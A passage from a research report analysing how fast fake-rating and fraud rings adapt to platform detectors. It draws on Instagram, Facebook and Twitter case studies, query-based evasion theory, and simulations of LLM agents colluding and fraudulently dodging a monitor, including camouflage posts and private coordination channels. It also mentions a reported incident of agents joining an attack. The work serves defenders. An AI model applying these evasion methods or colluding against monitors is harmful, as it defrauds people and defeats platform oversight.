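| 36 | Cancelled all newly seen tokens each day | hublaa.me declined, closed on day 45 and returned on day 51 with 120 likes; official-liker.net delivered between 110 and 192 |
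| 46 | Limited the likes sent from any one internet address | official-liker.net stopped at once; hublaa.me got round the limit |
| 55 | Switched on a synchrony detector | No major effect |
| 70 | Blocked likes from hublaa.me's two hosting networks | hublaa.me stopped |

The first step gives the clearest recovery time of the three platforms. Within 11 days of the new limit, official-liker.net was delivering more than four fifths of its earlier volume. The researchers thought it had enough tokens to use each one less often.

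Cancelling tokens failed for a similar reason. On day 23 Facebook cancelled about 141,000 of hublaa.me's tokens, yet the ring delivered only 22% fewer likes per request. Members who came back for more likes handed over new tokens, and the honeypots picked up only some of these each day, so Facebook could not exhaust the supply.

Neither ring necessarily learned anything from these steps. A synchrony detector looks for accounts that repeatedly act together, and a ring that picks accounts at random from a pool of hundreds of thousands will rarely use the same ones together. Of the hublaa.me accounts that liked the honeypots' posts, 76% liked only one. The ring also spread each account's likes over time, and the honeypots gave only five to ten an hour. Nobody showed that hublaa.me adopted these habits in response to Facebook. A large ring can apparently evade a detector without adapting to it,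 in which case the ring's adaptation time is close to zero.

The limit on likes from each internet address worked because the rings sent their likes from their own servers, and official-liker.net had only a few addresses. Facebook could set the limit low without harming ordinary users, who do not send likes through access tokens in normal use. Other popular rings stopped on day 63, although it isn't clear whether they had kept working despite the limit since day 46 or whether it was applied to them later. hublaa.me had more than 6,000 addresses, but they all belonged to two hosting companies of the kind that ignores abuse complaints, and blocking both companies' networks ended its likes.

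These blocks were still working more than six months later. Facebook told CBS News that it no longer saw the activity but was investigating other techniques that could produce fake likes in smaller volumes. The rings may also have moved elsewhere. A service called Hublaagram was running on Instagram in 2017, and its name is nearly the same as hublaa.me, though neither study reports whether the same people ran both.

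Facebook had simpler ways to stop the rings, but they would have harmed honest users. It could have suspended the apps whose tokens the rings were using, or required every app to prove its identity with a secret code before liking a post. Of the 100 most popular apps, 55 had the weakness the rings exploited, and one of those had about 50 million monthly users. Many apps also ran entirely in the user's browser and had nowhere to keep such a code secret. The address limits took longer to find, but no major app developer complained about them.

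### Twitter's suspension of accounts for sale

In *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts*, Thomas, McCoy and colleagues (2013) studied merchants who registered Twitter accounts in bulk and sold them, mainly to spammers. These merchants did not trade ratings, but their case gives the best evidence of how quickly a market can replace the accounts a ring loses.

The researchers bought 121,027 Twitter accounts from 27 merchants over ten months. Each merchant's software chose names and filled in the sign-up form in regular ways. The researchers turned these patterns into a template for each merchant and applied the templates to every account registered since March 2012. Twitter suspended the several million accounts that matched. Based on the accounts they had bought, the researchers estimated that this removed 95% of the merchants' fraudulent accounts.

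The researchers then placed 16 orders with the ten merchants they believed had the largest stocks. Of the 14,067 accounts delivered, 90% were already suspended. One merchant replied that all the sellers had lost their stock and that he didn't know what Twitter had done. Two weeks later the researchers bought another 6,879 accounts, and 54% were suspended on delivery.

Merchants barely changed their prices, but the suspension briefly made working accounts much more expensive. At the median price of 4 cents, a buyer who got no replacements would have paid 40 cents per working account just after the suspension and about 9 cents two weeks later.

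It is unclear whether the merchants had learned to avoid the templates. Krebs on Security (2013), a news site about computer crime, took the fall from 90% to 54% as a sign that the templates were going out of date. It quoted Vern Paxson, one of the researchers, who said merchants "change things slightly" once they catch on. Thomas and colleagues describe the recovery as merchants creating new accounts. Twitter had suspended existing accounts but was still building the templates into its sign-up checks. Nobody reported how many of the new accounts matched the old templates, so the merchants may have spent those two weeks mostly restocking rather than learning to avoid detection.

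Merchants could restock quickly because buyers accepted new accounts. Merchants kept accounts for a median of 31 days before selling them, but some registered accounts to order and delivered them within a day. If buyers had needed accounts at least a month old, no merchant could have replaced the lost stock in two weeks.

The merchants also changed their registration methods while the templates were still secret. Several changed at about the same time, around October 2012 and again in January 2013, and otherwise kept their methods for long periods. Some templates would therefore have needed replacing after about three months even if no merchant had known about them. Thomas and colleagues suspected that these merchants used the same software and had received an update, although some may have been reselling each other's accounts. If the software was shared, a single update was enough to change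 several sellers' behaviour at once.

Keeping the templates current required buying more accounts. The researchers had spent over $5,000 on accounts, according to Krebs on Security, and Paxson said the hard part was the work of continuing to buy them. Few honest users seem to have lost their accounts. Only 0.08% of the suspended accounts asked for reinstatement, and Twitter judged 93% of those requests fraudulent. That leaves about six honest accounts per 100,000 suspended, if everyone wrongly suspended asked.

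### Filling in the time model

The three cases supply some of the terms in the time model.

| Countermeasure | Time to notice | Search and feedback delay | Rebuilding | Observed recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram: blocked follows | Immediate | Instant feedback; rounds not counted | None needed | Services kept running, but below the limit |
| Instagram: blocked likes | Up to three weeks at Hublaagram | Instant feedback; rounds not counted | None needed | Below the limit after three weeks; moved to other hosting networks later, no date given |
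| Instagram: delayed removal of follows | Not noticed in six weeks | One day, had anyone checked | None needed | No reaction |
| Facebook: limits on tokens and cancelled tokens | Not recorded | Feedback within a minute; no search visible | A few days for partial recovery | More than four fifths within 11 days after the first limit |
| Facebook: limits on addresses and hosting networks | Not recorded | Feedback within a minute; no successful search | New hosting needed | None in more than six months |
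| Twitter: mass suspension | Not timed; merchants knew by the first orders afterwards | Not recorded | Partial within two weeks | 46% of accounts working after two weeks |

None of the studies counted rounds, so they don't show how many dependent steps a search needs, but they do show how long a round took. A review broker on Amazon waited roughly 65 days per round, whereas a service on Instagram could see immediately that a follow had been blocked. The Instagram service could also apply what it learned to its customers' accounts in almost no time, because it controlled them from its own software and had nobody to retrain.

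Hublaagram reacted immediately to blocked follows but took three weeks to react to blocked likes. The difference gives a rough idea of how long the remaining human work took. If the researchers' guess is right, most of that time went on noticing the problem and writing a small piece of code. An AI agent that monitored its own results and could program would probably need only hours to do the same.

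The services recovered only partially by moving below Instagram's limit. They could still operate, but they delivered fewer follows per customer than before, so the detector was still partly effective. To recover fully, they had to move to new hosting networks, and the study gives no date for that move. A defender who assumed the detector stopped being useful as soon as the services reacted would underestimate its useful life.

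### How much of this still applies

The newest of these experiments dates from 2017, before language models could run accounts or write software on their own. Some of the findings depend little on the technology. For example, a platform that immediately refuses a request shows the sender that it has detected something, and better automation makes that information easier to use. The recovery times are less likely to hold, because AI agents could do the monitoring and programming faster. They are best treated as upper limits for a ring with similar resources.

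Rebuilding may not speed up as much. The Facebook rings recovered when real people came back and handed over new tokens, and an AI agent can't make that happen much sooner. But on a marketplace where one operator can register thousands of agents in an afternoon, a ring could rebuild without waiting for people to return.

The six months that Facebook's address blocks lasted are also a poor guide to how long such blocks would last now. Instagram used a similar signal, but it covered only the hosting networks that the services were using when the experiment began, so they could escape by moving to other networks. Facebook's limit on likes per address applied on any network, and a ring needed thousands of addresses to get round it. One of the Instagram services had a large set of proxies by the end of that study, and a ring with similar access could probably have outlasted Facebook's blocks too.

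The closure of Amazon review groups in 2022 is more recent, but it tested the effects of a lawsuit and the loss of recruiting channels, so it provides little evidence of how fast a ring learns to evade a detector.

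## How query access and automated search cut the number of trials

The Instagram services and Amazon's review brokers were both looking for behaviour that would pass. The Instagram services learned far more from each trial because they saw each refusal immediately, while the brokers saw only late deletions.

Suppose the marketplace flags a group once its members have returned more than a certain share of one another's ratings, and the ring of twenty translators knows everything about the detector except that share. With query access, each verdict can halve the range in which the limit lies, so seven verdicts can locate it to within one percentage point (2⁷ = 128). Without query access, the ring needs a real trial for every verdict. Seven rounds would take 455 days at the 65 days per round estimated for Amazon. Seven reliable comparisons would cost roughly $45,000 at the $6,400 estimated for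 each one there.

With query access, a ring can also change only one thing and see whether the verdict changes. A ban on a whole account doesn't allow that comparison. A detector that returns a score reveals more, since the ring can see that a change helped even if the account would still be flagged.

In the model of adaptation time, query access therefore reduces both the number of trials, n, and the wait for each result. Automated search reduces n further by using all the earlier results to choose the next trial. The brokers used rules of thumb instead. Automated search also makes a large n practical, since at one verdict a second, a program could try all 384,167 combinations of changes from the Weibo simulation in four and a half days.

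### The cheapest behaviour that passes

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, worked out how many queries such a search needs. They had spam filters in mind, but their definitions fit any detector that either flags or passes a case. They describe a behaviour as a list of n measurements, x = (x₁, …, xₙ). The detector gives c(x) = 1 if it flags the behaviour and c(x) = 0 if it passes it. The adversary has an ideal behaviour, xᵃ, which it would choose if there were no detector, and each departure from it has a cost:

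a(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|

Here aᵢ is how much the adversary loses by changing measurement i by one unit. For the translators, the ideal is the full exchange of 380 top marks, and every rating they give up makes the ring less useful. The adversary wants the behaviour that passes the detector with the smallest loss, which is the x that minimises a(x) among all x with c(x) = 0.

The adversary starts with one example that the detector flags and one that it passes, and can then query the detector on any behaviour. Lowd and Meek call a class of detectors learnable within a factor k if some method always finds a passing behaviour that costs at most k times the minimum, using a polynomial number of queries. The number of queries then grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of measurements and of the length of the descriptions of the detector and the two examples. With 35 measurements, n² is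 1,225, while 2ⁿ, which grows exponentially, is about 34 billion.

Their positive results concern linear detectors, which multiply each measurement by a weight, add up the products and flag the case if the total exceeds a threshold. With polynomially many queries, the adversary can get as close to the minimum cost as it likes if the measurements are continuous, and within a factor of two if they are yes-or-no and every change costs the same. Because each measurement contributes separately to the total, the adversary doesn't have to test every combination.

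The adversary doesn't need to understand the detector either. Lowd and Meek prove that for yes-or-no measurements, even deciding whether a particular measurement can ever change the verdict is NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves it efficiently in every case. The adversary can still find a behaviour that passes and gives up little of what it wants. *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) extends this search result to detectors for which either the flagged or the passed behaviours form a convex set, in which any blend of two members is also a member. One example is an anomaly detector that passes everything within a fixed distance of the average honest account. Keeping the model secret gives such a detector little protection if anyone can ask for verdicts.

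Some detectors resist this kind of search. Lowd and Meek give the example of one that passes only two behaviours. An adversary that knows the behaviour less useful to it can find the other only by luck or with exponentially many queries. That detector would be useless on a marketplace, where honest accounts behave in many different ways and nearly all of them have to pass.

Polynomial growth can still mean a lot of queries. Lowd and Meek trained two spam filters on 500,000 hand-labelled Hotmail messages and simulated an adversary that changed the words in a spam message. When it could choose from 1,000 common words, it needed a median of 10,000 queries against one filter and 25,000 against the other. With a dictionary of 23,000 words, the medians were 119,000 and 261,000, and the worst run took nearly 6.5 million. The adversary's changes were usually no more than 17% larger than the smallest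 that would have worked. In 16% of runs against one filter and 28% against the other, it never found a word that changed the filter's classification, so it could not begin its search.

Making 10,000 queries takes a week at one query a minute, but would take nearly 1,800 years at one Amazon round per query. Lowd and Meek designed the method to be easy to analyse, and note that an adversary who knows the field could manage with far fewer queries.

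### When a verdict depends on other accounts

The proofs assume that the adversary can set every value the detector measures. This holds for a spammer, who writes the whole message, but not for a translator in the ring, because a graph-based detector judges the translator partly by the ratings that the other nineteen give and receive. Several accounts have to act together to test a change, and the ring may lose all of them if the detector flags the group.

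The proofs also assume that the same behaviour always gets the same verdict. In a graph, a verdict can change because a neighbour acted, and the trials themselves alter the graph. If the translators test one pattern of mutual ratings and then another, the first may still be on record when the detector evaluates the second. A clean comparison needs two separate groups, which means forty accounts instead of twenty. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) also assumes that the detector doesn't adapt during the search.

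The number of measurements also grows quickly with the number of accounts. Twenty accounts can exchange 380 ratings and a hundred can exchange 9,900, not counting links to outsiders. The cost formula also fits badly because it adds up changes as if they were independent, when dropping one rating may make another worthless to the ring.

Graph-based detectors may still be easy to search, because a ring doesn't have to decide on each of 380 ratings separately. If all its members follow one rule with three adjustable settings, the ring only has to search over three numbers. Dependence on neighbours can even help the ring. *L2IR* (2026) describes fraudsters who surround a few fraudulent links with many links to honest users, which dilutes the signal and makes the detector miss more fraud. Lowd and Meek left several cases open, including detectors that judge linked cases together, give noisy verdicts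 or are frequently retrained. All three may well apply to a ring detector, so their theorems give no reliable estimate of n for it.

### Training simulated accounts and detectors against each other

An experiment can show how fast a search goes where no theorem applies. In *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations*, Tian and Rizoiu (November 2026) trained detectors and simulated influence accounts against each other. Influence accounts are fake accounts that a state runs to sway public opinion. The data came from 20 campaigns that Twitter had removed and archived between October 2018 and February 2021. The researchers used 12 campaigns for training, kept 8 for testing, and used honest accounts with similar topics and activity for comparison.

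Each simulated agent runs one account. For every post, it chooses an emotion, a type of post (such as a retweet) and how long to wait after the previous one, and a language model writes the text. The detector reads the posts in order. After each one, it flags the account, passes it as honest or waits for more, with a penalty for waiting. An agent trained to evade the detector learns only whether it finally flagged or passed the account, and never sees a score.

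The researchers gave the agents three different starts. One was a clone of the posting habits in the archived campaigns, another had already learned to attract engagement, and the paper labels the third SD. From each start, they trained one agent to evade detection, one to attract engagement, and one to do both. Training only for engagement made the account easier to catch than the archived clone in two of the three cases. A tenth agent, the control, kept the archived habits. Each agent faced its own detector. In the nine adaptive pairings, the agent and detector took turns learning, and each sometimes faced older versions of the other so that it could still handle abandoned tactics.

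Tian and Rizoiu then tested every agent against every detector, ranked the agents by average miss rate and trained a final detector on all of them, from the easiest to the hardest. They compared this population-trained detector with a static detector trained only on the twelve archived campaigns. Against adaptive agents, the static detector had a miss rate of 43% and a false-alarm rate of 12%, while the population-trained detector had rates of 15% and 10%. The comparison favours the population-trained detector because it had been trained on the same agents.

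The archived campaigns by actors absent from the training data are a fairer test. On these, the population-trained detector had an F1 score of 0.81, the static one 0.62, and IOHunter, an earlier detector that also uses links between accounts, 0.79. F1 combines the share of flagged accounts that are fake with the share of fake accounts that the detector flags, and a perfect detector scores 1. Training against adaptive agents therefore worked much better than static training, but it barely outperformed a good graph-based detector on archived campaigns.

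### How fast a fresh adversary got past each detector

A re-attack test trains a new simulated adversary against a frozen detector under a fixed budget. Tian and Rizoiu ran this test on four detectors, including one trained only against SD agents and one trained on the whole population of agents in random order. Each new adversary had 100 training iterations. In each iteration, it tried its current behaviour on a batch of simulated accounts and adjusted that behaviour based on the detector's verdicts. The researchers repeated each test five times and recorded when the miss rate first exceeded 50%.

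| Frozen detector | Clone start | Engagement start | SD start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | Iteration 18; final miss rate 0.78 | Iteration 41; 0.52 | Iteration 14; 0.81 |
| Trained against SD agents only | Iteration 29; 0.64 | Iteration 67; 0.41 | Never; 0.31 |
| Trained on the population, random order | Iteration 72; 0.37 | Never; 0.26 | Iteration 81; 0.34 |
| Trained on the population, easiest to hardest | Never; 0.23 | Never; 0.18 | Never; 0.22 |

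The static detector failed quickly against the clone and SD starts, and by the end it missed about four fifths of their accounts. Training against one kind of agent protected the detector mainly against that kind. The detector trained from the easiest agents to the hardest did best from every start, but its miss rate was still 6 to 8 percentage points higher against the fresh adversaries than against the agents it had trained on. The test doesn't show whether that rise would have continued after iteration 100.

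The iteration numbers are less certain than the final miss rates. According to the appendix, they come from a miss rate averaged over "a window of 80", with no unit given. If the unit were iterations, there would be no full average before iteration 80, and the adversary could not have crossed 50% at iteration 14. Perhaps the unit is something else, such as simulated accounts, or the number is a misprint. Three of the adversaries crossed 50% but had final miss rates below it. The crossings and the final rates were measured on different sets of accounts, so success on one set carried over only partly to the other.

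An iteration is not a day, but it does correspond to a round in the model of adaptation time, because its trials run together and their results shape the next batch. Multiplying the iterations by the length of a round gives a rough conversion:

| Length of a round | Static detector reaches a 50% miss rate | Detector trained from easiest to hardest |
|---|---|---|
| One minute | 14 to 41 minutes | More than 100 minutes |
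| One day | 14 to 41 days | More than 100 days |
| 65 days | 2.5 to 7.3 years | More than 17 years |

Better training at least doubled the time in every row, while the length of a round changed it by a factor of tens of thousands. If a ring could get a verdict every minute, the test result would stay valid for less than two hours, even for the best detector.

A real ring might need more or less time than this. The simulation returned a verdict on every account, which no platform does. A real ring would also have to open a new batch of accounts for each round and would lose many of them. But the training method makes small adjustments by design, and an agent that could reason about why an account failed might need fewer rounds. The clones also had to stay close to the archived habits. In a separate check, they evaded detection 5 to 8 percentage points more often without that restriction.

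The results are even less certain for collusion. Each adversary controlled one account, and the detectors in the re-attack test judged each account by its own posts, so the test included nothing like twenty agents rating one another. Tian and Rizoiu did not run the re-attack test on IOHunter or any other graph-based detector. The fresh adversaries could change only the emotion, type and timing of posts, as the training population could, so the test doesn't show how well the best detector would handle a new kind of change. The campaigns also predate language-model agents.

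A 10% false-alarm rate would be too high for most marketplaces because it would flag 1,000 of every 10,000 honest sellers. A stricter limit on false alarms would raise the miss rates above those in the test.

### What language models can do with few or no queries

A ring also needs fewer trials if its first attempt is already close to passing. Several studies from 2026 suggest that language models can produce such an attempt. *Breaking and Defending LLM-Powered Social Media Bot Detection Systems* (Orenstein and Birman, 2026) tested detectors built on language models, using 1,000 bot accounts and 1,000 honest accounts from Twitter. Attacks limited to one attempt per account, with no access to the detector's internals, reduced accuracy by up to 48%. A defence that combined several models kept accuracy at about 86% under attack, with a false-alarm rate of about 13%.

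Fake raters have had similar success. In *TH-GNN* (2026), a language-model agent wrote reviews and rating histories for fake users of a recommender system. Each fake user could rate 10% of the catalogue, and the group promoted five items. The profiles got past every detector that relied only on odd text or only on the distribution of ratings, although the agent did not revise any profile after a detector's verdict.

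Graph-based detectors can also perform worse on networks made up entirely of agents. *Beyond Individual Mimicry* (2026) reports F1 scores of 60% to 70% for such detectors on a simulated network of language-model agents, compared with 85% to 95% on older datasets. The networks differ in other ways too, so the agents may not account for the whole drop. But if a ring starts with a 30% or 40% chance of evading detection, it has much less to learn than a broker who starts with a method that Amazon already catches.

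In *Rethinking Fraud Safety Evaluation* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a simulated fraudster used feedback from a language-model defender, rewriting each message according to whether the defender had just refused, asked a question or complied. Defenders that also received information about links between accounts refused fraud earlier than those that saw only the text, but the share of harmless conversations they rejected rose from 36% to between 84% and 89%. A detector can look robust against an adaptive adversary because it flags almost everyone, so a miss rate from any such test means little without the false-alarm rate.

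A language model can also look for a detector's weak spots without querying it, if it has information about the detector's internals. Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this for the defender at the online marketplace eBay in *Patching the Blind Spots*. They gave three language models a summary of a frozen fraud detector and the signals it underweighted, and asked for rules that would catch the fraud it missed. Each model made ten passes on a single workstation. The team then screened the rules against labelled transactions. The combined rules caught 2.26 percentage points more of the fraud at the same precision (the share of flagged transactions that are fraudulent), although one of the three models made the detector slightly worse when used alone.

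Thirty passes require few resources, so a ring that obtained the same information could run the same search, though it would lack eBay's labelled transactions for checking the results. In an offline test on an older eBay detector, rules fitted to one month of data still improved precision seven months later. The fraudsters had never faced those rules and had no reason to change, so the test shows that a weakness can last seven months if nobody fixes it, but not how quickly a ring would respond to a fix.

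## How parallel trials and shared policies shorten adaptation

In the re-attack tests, each simulated adversary controlled one account and learned alone. A ring of agents can run many trials at once and copy whatever worked to every member. In the model of adaptation time, parallel trials reduce the number of rounds, and copying reduces the time needed to spread a successful method. Both also leave traces that a defender can use.

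### What parallel trials reveal to the defender

Suppose again that a ring needs 40 trials over at least four 14-day rounds. Each trial uses one new account that behaves a little oddly. In a normal fortnight, about 30 new honest accounts behave just as oddly. If those accounts are independent, their number over m fortnights has a mean of 30m and a standard deviation of √(30m). The table compares four rings, using invented numbers.

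| Trials at once | Rounds | Search time | Trial accounts in total | Equally odd honest accounts in that time | Excess, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 280 days | 40 | 600 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 8 | 112 days | 40 | 240 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 4 | 56 days | 40 | 120 | 3.7 |
| 40 | 4 | 56 days | 160 | 120 | 14.6 |

The first three rings run the same 40 trials, but a faster search has fewer honest accounts to blend in with. An operator that investigates any excess above three standard deviations would probably never notice the slowest ring. By day 42, two weeks before the search ends, it would notice the ring that runs ten trials at once. Running 40 at once saves no more time. The extra trials only let the ring repeat each test, which helps if the verdicts are noisy, but they would stand out in the first two weeks.

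A ring usually needs several accounts for each trial, because a graph-based detector scores accounts partly on their neighbours. If each trial takes 20 accounts, running just two at once adds 40 unusual accounts in a fortnight, which is more than seven standard deviations above the expected number. The full search uses 800 accounts however quickly it is run.

This calculation overstates the defender's chances because it assumes that the operator knows how many odd accounts are normal and is counting the right kind of odd behavior. The operator also has to act before the search ends. If the ring can get a verdict every minute, the operator sees the excess of odd accounts only after the ring has its answer. Parallel trials therefore help the defender mainly when each round is long.

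### Copying a lesson makes the members alike

Unlike a review broker, an operator whose agents run on a shared policy has no people to retrain. But if every agent behaves the same way, a detector that learns to catch one can catch the rest. Twitter's mass suspension worked this way because a single template could match all of a merchant's accounts.

Suppose that in any month the operator of the translators' marketplace has a 20% chance of learning to catch a given policy. The ring of twenty then loses four accounts a month on average, however many policies it uses, but using more policies makes a collapse less likely. If all twenty agents share one policy, the ring has a 20% chance of losing more than half its members in a month. That chance falls to 2.7% with four policies, each shared by five agents, and to about 0.06% with twenty unrelated policies. However, a ring with twenty policies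 has to find and maintain twenty ways of behaving, so it gives up most of the speed that sharing offered.

Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, measured how sharing affects a group's success and uniformity. On a simulated social network, ten campaign agents promoted a political candidate and a hashtag among 40 ordinary agents with profiles from real Twitter users. The campaign agents had the same goal in all three arrangements tested. In the first they did not know who their teammates were, in the second they did, and in the third they also met in a private channel every five steps of a 50-step run to review how their recent posts had done. Each agent then proposed three changes, and a separate agent ranked the proposals and sent the top five back to all ten. The resulting joint strategy was in effect a shared policy with regular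 updates.

| Measure | Same goal only | Teammates known | Joint strategy | Ordinary agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of original posts | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61 to 0.63 |
| Overlap in the posts they re-shared | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Reciprocity within the group | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.65 | Not reported |
| Density of links within the group | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.89 | Not reported |
| Re-shares by ordinary agents per campaign post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 | Does not apply |

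Ordinary agents re-shared the campaign's posts 59% more often when the campaign's agents followed a joint strategy than when they had only a goal in common. Knowing their teammates was enough to produce more than half of that gain. The campaign's agents also became easier to tell apart from everyone else on every measure that a collusion detector might use. However, most of the similarity in their wording was present even when they didn't know their teammates (a score of 0.89), so keeping members of a ring from communicating would not make them look independent.

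Orlando and colleagues did not run a detector or ask the agents to avoid one. The agents recommended shared key phrases to each other, which a ring that knew about a text-similarity detector would be unlikely to do. A shared policy can also include an instruction for every agent to vary its wording. Varying whom the agents support is harder, because a ring exists to rate its own members or its client. Part of the gap in wording probably came from the task, since all ten agents were promoting the same candidate. If many honest sellers in a marketplace used the same commercial agent, their accounts would also look more alike, and the gap would shrink.

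The ring may be more effective if its members do not all behave identically. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025) simulated misinformation and e-commerce fraud, and found that decentralised groups did more damage than centrally directed ones and adjusted their tactics when the platform flagged their content. A ring might therefore share the results of its trials and let each member decide how to use them, although this would slow adaptation somewhat.

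### Ten colluding agents and a monitor

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Agents Collude Online*, ran the most direct test of a group that learns from its own losses. They simulated financial fraud on a social network with 100 benign agents and 10 malicious ones. Agents could post, comment and follow each other in public, send private messages and transfer money. The malicious agents began with 140 fraudulent posts covering scams such as fake lotteries, investments and romances. To succeed, they had to attract a victim in public, build trust in private and then obtain a payment.

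The researchers made the malicious agents about as active as the benign ones, so a monitor could not identify them by activity alone. Each malicious agent could recognise its accomplices' posts, and its instructions included a summary of the group's progress and the lessons other members had drawn from their own attempts. One agent's lesson could therefore reach all ten without anyone having to teach it.

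The benign agents ran on Qwen-2.5-32B, a mid-sized open model, and the researchers tried 16 different models for the malicious ones. Malicious agents running on DeepSeek-R1, a stronger open model that reasons before it answers, defrauded 41% of the benign agents. When the researchers removed the private channel the malicious agents used to share information and plan, that figure fell to 17%, and the share of private conversations that ended in fraud fell from 60% to 35%.

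DeepSeek-R1 agents used their accomplices more than weaker models did. Among their targets, 41% were privately approached by at least two agents, compared with 6% for agents running on DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model from the same company. They also commented on each other's posts more often, which made the posts look popular and kept them circulating. Members of a rating ring do the same when they praise each other. The two models differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much of DeepSeek-R1's success came from this teamwork. The test with and without the channel is better evidence because it used the same model both times.

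Ren and colleagues then added a monitor, DeepSeek-V3 instructed to look for fraud. It read each agent's public posts and comments, gave the agent a risk score between 0 and 1, and removed the agent if the score passed a threshold. When the malicious agents also ran on DeepSeek-V3, the monitor cut the share of benign agents defrauded from 15% to 3%.

In a further test, the malicious agents could adapt. The researchers ran five rounds of bans and removed 20% of the malicious agents in each. After every ban, the survivors received a record of the banned accomplice's public actions and used it to revise their own behaviour. The monitor's recall, the share of malicious agents it caught, fell from roughly 90% to about 75%. It removed no benign agents.

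The survivors learned which accounts the monitor had banned, but not the accounts' scores or the reasons for the bans. They also could not query the monitor about a planned change before trying it. A ring on a platform that bans accounts publicly would have similar information if it kept records of its own members. In the simulation, the survivors learned of each ban immediately. If a platform waited two months to ban an account, the same five rounds would take most of a year.

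The monitor tended to miss malicious agents like one that posted mainly about art and charity, with an occasional urgent request for money or advertisement for a get-rich-quick course. The monitor gave more weight to the harmless posts and let the agent through. This camouflage worked because the monitor assessed each account on its own. A detector that compared accounts might have identified the others supporting this agent, but the researchers didn't test such a detector.

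### What ten agents in a simulation can show

The experiment shows that a group of agents can learn from bans without human help using current methods, and that a monitor can lose some of its effectiveness within five rounds while still catching most of the group. It doesn't measure adaptation time, because the adaptive test counted bans but not victims. The results therefore don't show whether the survivors had found a way to defraud people at an acceptable rate of loss.

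With only ten malicious agents at the start, each one accounts for ten percentage points of recall. If the researchers removed two of the original ten in each round, only two were left for the last round. There is also some doubt about the starting recall, because the paper's main text gives the monitor's recall as 74.5% without mentioning adaptation, while a separate case study reports that the monitor missed about 10% of malicious agents. The direction of the change is plausible, but its size is uncertain.

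The finding that the monitor removed no benign agents should also be read with caution. With zero errors among 100 agents, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%. At that rate, a marketplace with 10,000 honest sellers would see 300 wrongful bans. The simulated benign agents also posted about topics like hiking, whereas real sellers often write about money and so may trigger more false alarms.

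The private channel made a difference of 24 percentage points, which is larger than the noise in the results. For DeepSeek-V3, the paper reports that the group defrauded 11%, 12% and 15% of benign agents in what look like the same conditions, so differences of a few points mean little. How much difference the channel would make elsewhere depends on the victims. When the benign agents ran on DeepSeek-V3 instead of the weaker Qwen model, malicious DeepSeek-V3 agents defrauded only 1% of them.

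Larger groups did not work faster. With 100 malicious and 1,000 benign agents, the malicious group had defrauded 7.4% of its targets by step 50, compared with 13% for the group of ten. By step 100 the two were nearly level, at 16.5% and 18%. With ten malicious agents, raising the number of benign agents from 100 to 500 cut the share defrauded from 12% to 1.4%. Neither test involved evading a monitor, so the results don't measure how group size affects adaptation, but they do suggest that a model should not assume ten times as many agents would adapt in a tenth of the time.

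The benign agents could share information too. When all of them were instructed to warn others about attempted fraud, the share defrauded fell from 15% to 2%, and the effect was nearly as strong when only half took part. Honest users of a marketplace can share warnings as quickly as a collusion ring shares what it learns, if they recognise the fraud. Fraud is harder to recognise with ratings, because a buyer who chooses a seller with bought ratings may never find out that they were bought.

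### The malicious-swarm argument

The case that agents could adapt almost at once comes from research on political influence. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder and colleagues describe swarms of AI agents that keep persistent identities, coordinate towards a shared goal while varying their tone, and adapt in real time with little human oversight. They argue that, with enough feedback, a swarm could run "millions of micro-A/B tests", each comparing two versions of a message. It could then spread the better versions at machine speed and improve far faster than people can.

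In the model's terms, the argument is that k becomes enormous and the time to spread a lesson falls to nearly zero. Neither change affects the minimum number of rounds or the feedback delay. Replies and likes arrive within minutes, so a swarm could quickly learn which wording attracts attention. A collusion detector's verdict may take weeks, and a swarm that needs it has to wait. Real-time adaptation is therefore much more plausible for persuasion than for evading a slow detector. It would be plausible for both on a platform that shows its verdicts immediately.

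Schroeder and colleagues present these abilities as projections. In a later paper, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) are more cautious about how close they are. They write that fully autonomous swarms are "not yet proven to be widely deployed", although their components are advancing rapidly. They place AI-assisted campaigns on four levels. On the first and lowest, people use AI to write or translate messages. On the second, there are many artificial personas, still largely under human direction. On the third, agents change their messages and targets in response to feedback with less supervision, and on the fourth they also revise their own intermediate goals.

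They expect operations that combine people and AI to come before autonomous swarms. In these combined operations, people would supply account access, local knowledge and strategic judgement. At the first two levels, a ring still has to wait for a person to notice a problem and choose a response, as Hublaagram may have done on Instagram. The near-instant adaptation in the swarm argument starts only at the third level.

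The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that no autonomous swarms exist, because a swarm that passed as a crowd of ordinary users would not appear in the record. The scale of coordination is less speculative. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files during an incident in July 2026, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

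### What slows a group of agents

Agents often coordinate badly. Ren and colleagues had a language model examine samples of the malicious agents' behaviour for common failures. It found agents repeating completed steps in 87% of samples from Qwen-2.5-72B, 70% from GPT-4o and 9% from DeepSeek-R1. Agents strayed from their task in 61% of the Qwen samples and 15% of the DeepSeek-R1 samples. A ring that repeats finished trials wastes accounts and has a higher n in the model. Each percentage rests on only 20 to 33 samples, but the gap between the strongest and weakest models is wide. Poor coordination will probably become less of an obstacle as models improve.

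Refusals slowed the simulated fraudsters even less. Llama-3.1-405B often did nothing, but the other models rarely declined, even though their instructions openly described a scam. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the researchers call the most conservative, refused 0.3% of the time. Asking an agent to give a fellow seller five stars looks far more innocent than asking it to steal money, so a rating ring would probably face even fewer refusals. Newer models may behave differently, and these agents were acting in a simulation, where a refusal would have protected nobody.

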